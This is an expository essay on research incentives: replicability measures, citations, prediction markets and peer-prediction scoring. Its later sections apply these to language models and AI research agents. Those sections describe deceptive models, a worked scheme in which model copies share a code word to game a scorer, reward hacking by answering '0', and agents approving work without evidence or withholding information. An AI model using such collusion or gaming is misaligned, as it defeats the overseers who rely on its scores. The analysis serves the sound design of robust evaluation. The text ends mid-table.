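In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and all four could affect a reward for replicability:

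- Regressional effects arise because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If a predictor's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true replicability, papers that score two standard deviations above average will typically be only one standard deviation above average in replicability.
- Extremal effects arise when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Among ordinary papers, replicable claims are probably worth more, because a false finding is seldom useful. But many of the claims with a 0.99 chance of replicating are ones that nobody doubted, such as that people who sleep less feel more tired.
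- Causal effects come from the funder's own actions. Suppose careful teams tend to share their data, so that shared data are a sign of reliable work. If the funder requires everyone to share, careless teams will do so too, and sharing will no longer tell the two apart.
- Adversarial effects come from people who have their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If a funder pays for each replicable claim, authors can split one finding into five obvious ones.

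### Thirteen measures of success

Replicability is also hard to define. SCORE's researchers applied 13 measures of success, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, so that the original result counted towards its own confirmation. Measures that compare the two effect sizes gave some of the lowest rates, partly because they also count a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original. The median correlation between pairs of measures was 0.51, and the lowest was 0.20.

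Consider a study and a replication with the median SCORE figures. The original found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and the replication found 0.10 among 545. Four common criteria give these answers:

| Criterion | Did it replicate? |
|---|---|
| The new effect is significant in the same direction (p = 0.02) | Yes |
| The original 0.25 lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval (0.02 to 0.18) | No |
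| The two studies' confidence intervals overlap | Yes |
| The effect is significant when both sets of data are pooled | Yes |

A contract on this claim would therefore pay in full under three criteria and nothing under the fourth. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) examined 31 replication projects and found that replication rates within a project could differ substantially depending on the criterion. It also found signs that rates based on overlapping intervals are published more often when they are extreme.

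Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, disputes that all 13 measures deserve attention, arguing that a replication should test whether researchers can make the original claim again by the same statistical criterion. If the original researchers treated the size of the effect as part of the claim, the replication should also check whether the sizes differ meaningfully. On this view, researchers would use the other measures to answer different questions.

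A sponsor can name one criterion in advance so that traders know what they are betting on, but the results will still be noisy. *Evaluation of replication success*, published in *PLOS ONE* in September 2026, found that one original study and one replication are often not enough to tell whether a finding replicated. It also reanalysed the SCORE data, combining each pair of studies with methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, between 59.2% and 81.3% of pairs showed a significant effect.

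The right criterion for replication also depends on how people will use the answer. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) discusses a machine-learning model that Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi published in 2020. They trained it on replication teams' own verdicts, under which 39% of a set of psychology studies had replicated. Pooling the original and new data would have put the figure at 68%. Lee argues that the verdicts are a reasonable way to judge whether a new study got the same result, but a poor way to judge how much confidence a claim deserves, which the three researchers proposed as one use of the model. Lee also acknowledges that journals favour positive results, so pooling in the original data may make a weak claim look strong.

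The other checks on research have similar problems. The Center for Open Science reports that in SCORE's robustness work, independent analysts reached the original paper's conclusion 74% of the time, but their estimates were close to the original only 34% of the time by a strict standard and 57% by a looser one.

One kind of credibility also doesn't guarantee another. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 among replication, reproduction and robustness. The figure for reproduction and robustness is probably inaccurate, because claims that passed a reproduction were more likely to get a robustness check. Education had the highest replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). These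 estimates for single fields are uncertain, but a funder that rewards replicability shouldn't count on getting careful data handling as well. Other possible indicators of credibility had a median absolute correlation of only 0.08 with the three checks.

### Citations and replicability

Some evidence suggests that unreliable papers are cited more, which is a problem for a funder that would reward citations as a measure of importance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from the replication projects in psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that had failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that had replicated. The gap of about 16 citations a year didn't change significantly after the replication results were published. Only 12% of later citations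 of the failed papers mentioned the failure.

Papers that traders doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers can often tell that a result is shaky but accept weaker evidence when it is interesting. They couldn't test this explanation, because they had no data on the papers that journals rejected.

The gap is in dispute. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that it is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone, and their largest estimate comes from the 21 papers in *Nature* and *Science*. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) cites two other studies of the psychology replications that found no difference. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi's group later used machine learning to predict replicability for more than 14,000 psychology papers and found no link between predicted replicability and citation numbers,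 according to Medical Xpress (2023).

Researchers have also asked whether a failed replication costs a paper citations afterwards:

- Coupé and Reed started with 204 replicated studies in economics and compared them with other papers that had similar citation histories. They found no evidence of a penalty for failing.
- *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimates a reduction of 5% to 9% from a sample of 98 psychology articles, too small to distinguish from zero.
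- *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) finds an average decline of 14% over 14 years for 228 papers that failed.

Even if the largest of these estimates is right, a paper that fails to replicate still gets about 86% of the citations it would otherwise have received. Rewarding citations would therefore pay nearly as much for false claims as for true ones. But the evidence that replicability and citations conflict is weak, so a funder could plausibly reward both.

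### Judging before or after the results

Gross and Bergstrom argued in 2021 that reviewing finished research encourages high-risk projects, while reviewing proposals discourages them.

This can happen when researchers know things about their own projects that reviewers don't. Suppose reviewers value a study by how far it moves their opinion, measured as the squared change in their probability. They are considering two questions, each of which a study would settle for certain. Everyone puts the probability of a positive answer to the first question at 0.5. Reviewers put it at 0.1 for the second, but a researcher with unpublished evidence puts it at 0.5.

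| | Value if the answer is yes | Value if the answer is no | Reviewers expect | Researcher expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Long shot | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Reviewers who choose between proposals will fund the even question, but if they reward finished work, the researcher will choose the long shot. Rewarding predicted replicability at the proposal stage disadvantages long shots even more, because it gives no credit for how much a positive answer would change people's minds.

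Rewarding finished work has drawbacks too. Someone has to pay for the research until it is finished, and overconfident researchers will choose long shots because they overestimate their chances of success. Until another team repeats the study, reviewers may also reward a surprising result that is false as generously as one that is true.

### Writing for the predictor

If a journal pays authors for a high predicted chance of replication, they can earn the money by writing papers that resemble ones that replicated, even if the new claims would not hold up. Paying only when claims actually replicate avoids this problem, unless authors can interfere with the test.

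In the running example, 60% of papers are sound. Suppose a predictor uses a feature of the writing that appears in 80% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones. A paper with this feature is sound with probability 0.8. If all the authors of unsound papers learn to add the feature and nobody else changes anything, the probability becomes

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.40) = 0.55

which is lower than for papers in general. A predictor trained on older papers would still put it at 0.8.

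Some existing predictors may be easy to game. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained one version of their 2020 model on the words of each paper but not its statistics. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) found duplicate papers in the training data and showed that the scores in the later study of 14,000 papers correlate with language style. Style doesn't make a study replicate, and authors can change it far more easily than they can improve an experiment.

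In *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*, Crockett, Bai and colleagues (2023) also object to the small dataset. Lee reports their argument that developers usually train models for much simpler tasks on vastly more data, and that such a small dataset may have inflated the estimates of accuracy. In AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, some of the same researchers argue that such models can't replace the hard work of making research more credible.

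Altmejd and colleagues say the correlations in their statistical model don't identify causes, so nobody knows what would happen if researchers changed their practices to score well on it. Past accuracy is little help here, because the researchers whose papers were tested had no reason to try to raise their predicted replicability. The predictions are also weak. Abatayo and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.23 between SCORE's replication results and the human and machine forecasts.

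Imitating a feature that predicts replication does less harm if the feature is worth having. An author who doubles the sample size to raise a paper's predicted chance of replicating has still run a better study. But the same reward could push researchers towards questions they can study cheaply online, where large samples are easy to get.

### The cost of being wrong

The comparison between the safe and bold projects treated a failed claim as harmless. Supporters of rewarding replicability can reasonably object that other researchers waste years building on false claims, and that governments and doctors may act on them. Let L be the damage from a false claim that people accept, and assume for simplicity that true claims always replicate and false ones never do. Then

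safe project = 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × L
bold project = 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × L

The bold project is better only if L is below about 5.8. If L is 10, the safe project is worth 0.45 and the bold one −2.5.

But the funder can avoid most of the damage by testing the bold claim before anyone relies on it. The project is then worth 5 minus the cost of the replication, so it beats the safe project if the replication costs less than 4.55. Insisting on high replicability therefore makes the most sense when people will act on a claim without checking it further.

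SCORE's researchers similarly distinguish exploratory research, which produces many false leads and occasional big rewards, from policy and practice, which may need claims with well-established replicability. They say that nobody knows the best overall replication rate, and that the problem to solve is overconfidence. If a journal published an accurate forecast of 0.25 alongside the bold claim, readers would be less likely to rely on the claim too soon, and L would be smaller.

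### Thresholds, value weights and rewards for surprise

A funder could use replicability without simply choosing the claims with the highest forecasts. The main options treat the two projects very differently:

| Rule | Safe project | Bold project |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the predicted chance of replication | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Require a chance of at least 0.5 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pay the chance times the estimated value | 0.95 | 5 |
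| Pay for surprise if the claim replicates (average payment) | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold for predicted replicability, authors gain nothing by making their claims safer once they have passed it, so they can compete on importance. Market prices may also suit a threshold because low prices have been a reliable sign that a claim will fail to replicate. In the four projects before SCORE, accepting only claims priced above 0.5 would have raised the replication rate among accepted claims from 49% to 65%.

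The difficulty is where to put the threshold. If v is the value of a true claim and p is its probability, accepting the claim is worthwhile when

p × v > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (v + L)

With L = 2, a claim worth 1 needs a probability of at least 0.67, while a claim worth 20 needs only 0.09. A single threshold of 0.5 would be too lenient for minor claims and would exclude many valuable ones.

Weighting by value solves this problem if the funder can estimate value. If the safe project's author persuades the funder that the project is worth 6 instead of 1, its score rises to 5.7 and it beats the bold project. Even if nobody exaggerates, choosing the project with the highest estimate favours projects the funder has overrated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from pursuing a measure depends on how the gap between the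 measure and the true goal is distributed. If the gap has a long tail, so that very large errors are fairly common, pursuing the measure too hard can make the true outcome worse. Estimates of the value of bold ideas may well have such a tail. Capping the estimates would limit the damage, and with a cap of 10 the bold project would still beat a safe project valued at 1, by 2.5 to 0.95.

The funder could also reward surprising results that hold up, without estimating their value. Before a study begins, a market sets a price for the chance that the study will produce a claim that replicates. If the claim replicates, the author receives 1/price. The safe project would pay 1.05 and the bold one 4, so an author who agrees with the market expects 1 from either. An author with good reason to put the bold project's chance at 0.5 expects 2 from it. This rule encourages researchers to work on questions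 where they know something that others don't.

However, a surprising result can be trivial. If the funder multiplied the payment by the claim's value, v, to account for this, the average payment would equal v whatever the chance of success. A project worth 21 with a 1% chance of success would then earn more on average than the bold project.

Rewards for surprise also require more than one replication. Suppose 2% of long-shot claims are true, and replications succeed for 90% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones. Then only 42% of claims that replicate once are true, compared with 96% of those that replicate twice, provided that the two replications don't share a mistake. The funder would do better to withhold payment until a second team has succeeded, although authors would then wait even longer for their money.

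## Language models as reporters and traders

Language models can write reviews and trade in prediction markets, so a developer could apply these mechanisms to them. Instead of money, the developer can use a model's score as a training reward, adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Language models can also do the scoring, which extends peer prediction from short lists of verdicts to free text.

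### Scoring one review by how well it predicts another

Two written reviews almost never match word for word, so a journal can't count agreements between them. But a language model can assign a probability to any text by predicting it piece by piece. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used these probabilities in place of the prior that the original form of peer prediction needs. Review A earns

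log P(review B | review A) − log P(review B)

so it scores well if reading it makes review B easier to predict.

The formula also works for the one-word verdicts in the running example. A report of "favourable" raises the probability that the colleague reports the same from 0.60 to 0.70. The reviewer scores ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.15 if the colleague also reports "favourable" and ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 if not. A reviewer with a favourable impression therefore expects to score 0.02 by reporting honestly and −0.11 by lying. Over all papers, honest reviewers average 0.031, the mutual information calculated earlier.

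Two reviews that merely paraphrase the abstract also help to predict each other. To avoid rewarding this, a second version of the score gives the model the abstract in both terms:

log P(review B | review A, abstract) − log P(review B | abstract)

This removes one low-effort signal, though reviewers could still coordinate on others. Lu and colleagues also have a language model rewrite each review in a standard style before scoring it.

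They tested both versions on published reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The drop was larger when the score took the abstract into account. These models are now old, and nobody in the test earned money from a score. The comparison review was also human-written, so human reviews may have scored better partly because they resembled it in ways that the rewriting didn't remove.

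### A small model scoring larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the same kind of score to evaluate and train language models:

1. Several models answer a question separately.
2. Another model, the scorer, reads three earlier questions with the answers that two of the models gave. It then reads the new question and the first model's answer.
3. The researchers calculate the log-probability that the scorer gives to the second model's actual answer.
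4. They repeat the calculation without showing the scorer any of the first model's answers. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the first model's score.
5. They do this for every pair of models and add up the results.

The scorer doesn't need the right answer. If all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when priors differ, if there are many answering models and many scorers, all drawn from the same population.

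Their test set had 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the training experiment, they first made Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scorer had only 135 million parameters. Training restored less when a judge model chose the preferred answers by rating each from 1 to 10, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

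The result depends partly on which models supplied the answers. The researchers used four copies of Llama and told only one to deceive, so the scorer mostly compared answers with honest ones.

The researchers also tested whether they could use scores to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size, while peer prediction still worked with a gap of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scorer can work out less of the answer alone than a strong one, so it relies more on another model's answer and its prediction suffers more when that answer is misleading.

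A scorer can also be too strong. In a separate test, the researchers measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
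| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest scorer, correct answers earned less than wrong ones on average. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they compare average scores and accuracy by subject. They recommend testing several scorers on questions with known answers before choosing one, so the method still needs some ground truth. A scorer that works in one field may also fail in another. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

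### When most of the answers are deceptive

Appendix B of the same paper reports tests in which one, two or three of four Llama copies were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, the honest copies scored above one or two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. With this smaller scorer, a copy's score generally fell if it alone switched from honesty to deception, however many of the others were already deceiving.

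The deceivers in these tests were each told to give a convincing false answer, but they had no joint plan. Models that coordinated could score much higher. Suppose two copies end every answer with the same word, chosen from a list of a thousand by applying a rule to the question. The scorer can't work out the rule, but it can learn from the earlier examples that the last words always match. One answer then makes the other's last word nearly certain instead of a one-in-a-thousand guess, which can add as much as ln(1000) = 6.9 to the score. An honest choice between "favourable" and "unfavourable" can add at most ln 2 = 0.69 on average.

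Qiu and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this plan because it assumes that a model can only report or alter its own answer. Here the code word comes from the question, which both copies can see. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't deal with collusion.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that these scores require. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead ask a model whether two responses come from the same source, for example whether two summaries describe the same document. Some pairs really do, and others are shuffled. The score is

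share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs recognised − 1

In the running example, a model that answers "same paper" whenever two verdicts match would correctly classify 64% of real pairs and 48% of shuffled ones. The score is 0.12, the same as honest reviewers get under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

Across ten domains, scores based on shared information distinguished pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one problematic response with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then altered responses to mislead the evaluator, for instance by making them more uniform. The same-source score kept an AUC above 0.70, while the AUC for models acting as judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

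This is good evidence that the question put to a model affects how easily others can fool it. But even at the best AUC, the wrong pair ranks higher nearly a quarter of the time, so the score is better suited to averaging over many responses than to rewarding a single review. Robertson and Koyejo also warn that the guarantee can fail if participants add shared but unhelpful content. A code word, for example, could earn the maximum score of 1.

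### Whether AI traders can combine their evidence

A market has to do more than collect honest reports, because each trader must infer what others know from their trades. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this with teams of three AI traders and an automated dealer that followed the logarithmic market scoring rule. Three independent yes-or-no facts determined whether a contract paid out. No trader knew all three, but together they always knew enough to settle the question. In theory, rational traders should have reached the right price at all four levels of difficulty:

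| Level | What each trader knew | The contract paid if | The facts | Median price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two were "yes" | All "yes" | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three were "yes" | Two "yes", one "no" | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three were "yes" | All "yes" | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two were "yes" | All "yes" | 0.50 |

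These medians come from markets with eight models in January 2026. Across all levels, the median was 0.91.

The hardest level requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees that the second and third facts are "yes" but doesn't know the first, so sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that at least one of those two facts is "yes", since otherwise the price would be 0. The second trader sees that the first and third facts are "yes" and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third fact had been "no", the second trader could have worked out the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader, who knows the first two facts, should therefore conclude that the third is also "yes" and move the price to 0.

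In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right price was:

| Level | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 22% | 17% |

At the hardest level, the newer models mainly avoided bad mistakes. 10% of their markets were confidently wrong, compared with 30% across all the January teams, but 66% ended near 0.5, up from 38%. A sponsor who sees a price of 0.5 can't tell whether the evidence is balanced or the traders have failed to combine it.

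Letting traders post public comments made no significant difference, even though they could have solved every market by truthfully stating what they knew. They often withheld information, and their public comments averaged 40 words, while their private notes averaged 84.

Galanis points out that people in similar experiments rarely manage more than two steps of this kind of reasoning, so the failure isn't unique to AI. Stronger models have also come out since April. Replication markets also differ because even the traders' combined evidence rarely settles whether a claim will replicate.

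### When models make the same mistakes

Peer prediction rewards agreement beyond chance, but two language models may agree because they have learned the same misconception.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models from different developers decide how 1,189 prediction market questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about

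0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91

of the questions. The actual figure was 82.9%, barely better than the best single model. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When the model DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% overall.

All three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114 of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been unanimously wrong on about seven. Correlated errors matter for Science Markets, a platform that settles a question only when three AI models agree. Some of the correlation arose because all three models read the same search results. In one case, none of the sources mentioned that the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, and all three wrongly concluded that he hadn't. Reviewers of the same paper have a similar problem if it leaves out a failed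 experiment.

Letting the models debate didn't help. Accuracy was about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The reported changes don't support this explanation well, because the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two out of 3,567. Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the models read one another's arguments.

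Other tests found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

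Shared errors can even raise the payments. Suppose two reviewers are as accurate as those in the running example, but with probability s the second simply has the same impression as the first, right or wrong. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each then earns on average

0.12 + 0.36 × s

Two models that always have the same impression earn 0.48, four times as much as independent reviewers, even though the second report gives the journal no new information.

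### Copies that learn together

Checking whether anyone gains by changing strategy alone is a useful test for people who decide separately. But a developer may train many copies of one model on the same reward, and each update changes every copy. In that case, the reward the copies could gain by changing strategy together matters more.

Suppose a journal pays for simple agreement, and each copy randomly reports a share v of its unfavourable impressions as favourable. Each copy's average payment is

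0.64 − 0.08v + 0.44v²

A little leniency lowers the reward, so small changes don't undermine honest reporting. Once v passes 0.09, further leniency raises the reward, and at v = 1 every copy approves everything and receives a reward of 1. A single large update could move all the copies past 0.09 together, whereas separate reviewers would each have to become more lenient on their own.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts at a science problem. After 846 training steps, the model earned the full reward for giving "0" as its final answer to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel, even though its written reasoning contained the correct answers.

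Peer prediction with log-probabilities would remove the reward for this trick. If every answer is "0", the scorer can predict the next "0" without seeing another answer, so the score is zero. A shared code word that changes with the question would still earn a reward. One copy gains nothing by using it alone, so the danger doesn't show up when only lone departures are analyzed. But copies of one model probably share odd habits of wording already, and even if they never communicate or plan, training could strengthen whichever habits make their answers easier to predict from one another.

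Qiu and colleagues' training experiment doesn't test this risk, because they collected the answers before training began. The model could learn to prefer higher-scoring answers, but it couldn't adapt to other copies that were changing at the same time.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can also entrench mistakes that it already makes. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct one. Under a majority-vote reward,

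rate of change of p = η × p(1 − p) × G(p)

where η is the learning rate, and G(p) is positive when p is above a half and negative when it is below. A model that starts at 0.6 therefore moves towards always being right, while one that starts at 0.4 moves towards always being wrong. The paper's alternative is to reward each model using the answers of a diverse group of other models. This helps only if those models don't share the mistake.

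Using diverse evaluators doesn't always prevent training from collapsing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models, three of them fixed models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but training still collapsed in its late stages, as it had with a single evaluator.

Majority-vote rewards don't always fail, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that their ability to replace verified answers depends on whether their errors share a component across a batch of training questions. Unrelated errors may largely cancel out, but a common misconception would repeatedly push the model in the same direction.

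Training can also reduce careless agreement. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that AI agents that repeatedly checked each other's work began approving it without the required evidence, and that training cut this from 65% of episodes to 1%.

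## Scoring the contributions of AI research agents

A large team of AI agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, according to Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. To reward such a team, a developer has to measure what it achieved and then decide how much credit each agent gets. Dividing the credit is hard even when a proof checker has accepted the result, because many of the agents presumably worked on approaches that failed, and some of those failures helped the others rule out approaches.

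The developer could avoid the problem by rewarding each agent separately, such as for each paper it writes. But then all the agents could earn more by writing more papers, even if the team discovered nothing new. If the agents' rewards add up to the value of the team's output, they can't all earn more unless that value grows.

### Google DeepMind's market for ideas

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagined AI agents paying one another for data, equipment and computing time, perhaps in a currency of their own so that a crash in their markets wouldn't spread to the human economy. In September 2026, Tomašev and colleagues worked out a version for science. Suppose an agent thinks that a certain molecule would make a good catalyst. Its idea would go through four stages:

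1. **Anchoring.** The agent records a cryptographic hash of its prompt, context and experimental plan on a permanent ledger. A hash is a short code computed from a document that doesn't reveal the contents, so the agent can later prove that it had the idea first.
2. **Evaluation.** Independent AI critics stake tokens or computing credits on whether the idea is sound and feasible, which gives it a price.
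3. **Brokerage.** The idea becomes a tradeable token that carries legal rights, and a laboratory able to run the experiment buys a licence.
4. **Payout.** If the experiment succeeds, a program automatically pays royalties to the agent that had the idea.

In a Sybil attack, one person could run thousands of agents under false identities to push up the price of an idea. To guard against this, the proposal would require institutions to verify who is behind each agent, give more influence to agents with a good record, make traders put up a stake, and monitor the market for collusion. Tomašev and colleagues concede that giving an AI agent a lasting identity is an open problem, because agents can be copied, create sub-agents and modify their own software.

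The payout also requires a reliable record of what happened in the laboratory. Instruments would therefore contain secure hardware that signs and timestamps each raw measurement. A signature shows which instrument produced a measurement, but someone could still have loaded the wrong sample. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add that laboratories may have to confirm where their compounds came from and check that nobody has fed the sensors false inputs.

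The market would guard against fabricated data by holding back part of an agent's royalties and offering an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment. Auditors would be drawn at random and wouldn't know whose work they were checking or what other auditors had found. The agent would receive the withheld royalties only after a successful replication, and anyone caught colluding would lose their stake.

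The full scheme has not been tried, and the paper reports no experiment. The most similar system to the evaluation stage that has been tested is the market of trading programs that Chakravorti and colleagues ran on SCORE claims. Without human traders, that market did no better than a constant forecast. Today's language-model agents might do better.

### Designing the market as well as the traders

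An agent trained to earn money in a market learns to do whatever the market pays for. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should therefore design the market as well as improve the traders. They write about finance, but the argument applies equally to research. A sponsor would first state an objective for the whole market, such as price accuracy minus the cost of running the market, and then choose the rules for pricing, evidence, settlement and trading together.

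A preregistered simulation tested this using contracts on whether datasets would be released by a given date. The sponsor had a fixed budget for gathering evidence, subsidising an automated dealer and checking outcomes. The market's score was the total improvement in the Brier score over the opening forecasts, minus 0.5 for each contract settled wrongly. Tuning the rules together gave an average score of 4.69, compared with 2.62 when each part of the market had its own goal, and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

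Most of the gain came from processing trades in batches, which stopped fast agents from trading ahead of slower participants. Batching made no difference when all the traders were agents, so a society made up only of AI research agents might gain much less. Planning evidence-gathering and outcome checks together brought little of the benefit that Chen and colleagues had expected.

Chen and colleagues' result on paying for evidence is more relevant to research. When the sponsor paid for each report, the program that gathered evidence reposted old news, and wrongly settled contracts rose from an average of 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. The researchers acknowledge that this follows largely from how they built the simulation. When two Claude models read the news, reposts hardly affected the accuracy of the models' forecasts. Still, a funder who pays by the paper has good reason to expect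 repetition. Chen and colleagues recommend paying for what new evidence adds, and counting copies of one agent as a single source when they agree.

### A paper as a trade

The logarithmic market scoring rule, which sets prices in many replication markets, offers one way to pay for what a paper adds. Suppose a funder asks whether a compound slows the growth of a tumour in mice, and opens the question at 0.5. An agent runs a study, publishes it and moves the forecast to 0.8. With b = 100, it receives

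100 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 47 if the claim holds
100 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −92 if it doesn't

An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 expects to gain 19. An agent that invented its data and still believes the probability is 0.5 expects to lose 22, provided it can't influence the test that settles the question.

Later papers earn money in the same way:

| Paper | Forecast before and after | Payment if the claim holds | Payment if it doesn't |
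|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.5 to 0.8 | 47 | −92 |
| Larger study | 0.8 to 0.9 | 12 | −69 |
| Paper that finds an error in both | 0.9 to 0.3 | −110 | 195 |
| All three together | 0.5 to 0.3 | −51 | 34 |

As in a replication market, the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. It therefore measures how far the group moved the forecast towards the truth, and each agent's payment is its share. A paper that repeats known evidence earns nothing because it gives nobody a reason to move the forecast. Splitting one result into five papers earns no more, since the five small moves together pay the same as one large one.

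The funder sets b according to the importance of the question. If a question matters ten times as much, b becomes 1,000 and the first study earns 470 or loses 916. b also determines which studies are worth running. A study that will move an even forecast to either 0.8 or 0.2 has an expected profit of 0.193 × b. If the study costs 1,000 dollars, b must be at least 5,190 dollars for it to break even, and at that b the funder could lose up to 3,600 dollars on the question.

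Human traders have used this payment rule to forecast replications, with the mixed results described earlier. Nobody appears to have used it to pay human or AI authors for papers. It also has the market's other problems, including late settlement.

### Who asks the questions

An agent can earn money only on a question that somebody has already posted. The first agent to raise the question of whether a gut bacterium causes a disease earns nothing for doing so, and other agents may collect the whole reward for answering it.

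The funder could let agents post their own questions, but an agent could then open a question at 0.5, immediately submit an answer it already knew, and collect up to 69. Charging 69 to open a question would remove this profit but also charge agents for asking good questions. The funder could instead give whoever asked a question a tenth of what its answers earn. That would still favour questions that are easy to settle, unless somebody judged which ones deserved a reward.

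Setting b requires the same kind of judgement. If a funder gives a question a b of 1,000 because it is fashionable, when it deserves 100, agents will find it profitable to spend up to ten times too much on answering it. If the funder asks agents for advice on b, they have a reason to recommend the questions they are best at answering.

Tomašev and colleagues expect a profit-driven market to neglect diseases that mainly affect poor people. They suggest that governments and charities promise in advance to pay for a validated treatment. In the paper-as-trade design, such a promise would mean a large b. This would make neglected work profitable, but people would still have to decide which work deserves the money.

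### Credit for shared groundwork

Suppose one agent builds a dataset, and another uses it to produce a result worth 20. The dataset doesn't move any forecast by itself, so the agent that built it earns nothing from the trade.

One alternative is leave-one-out credit, which pays each agent the amount by which the result would have been worse without it. Another is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined. For two agents, the rules give:

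| Case | Paying for trades | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
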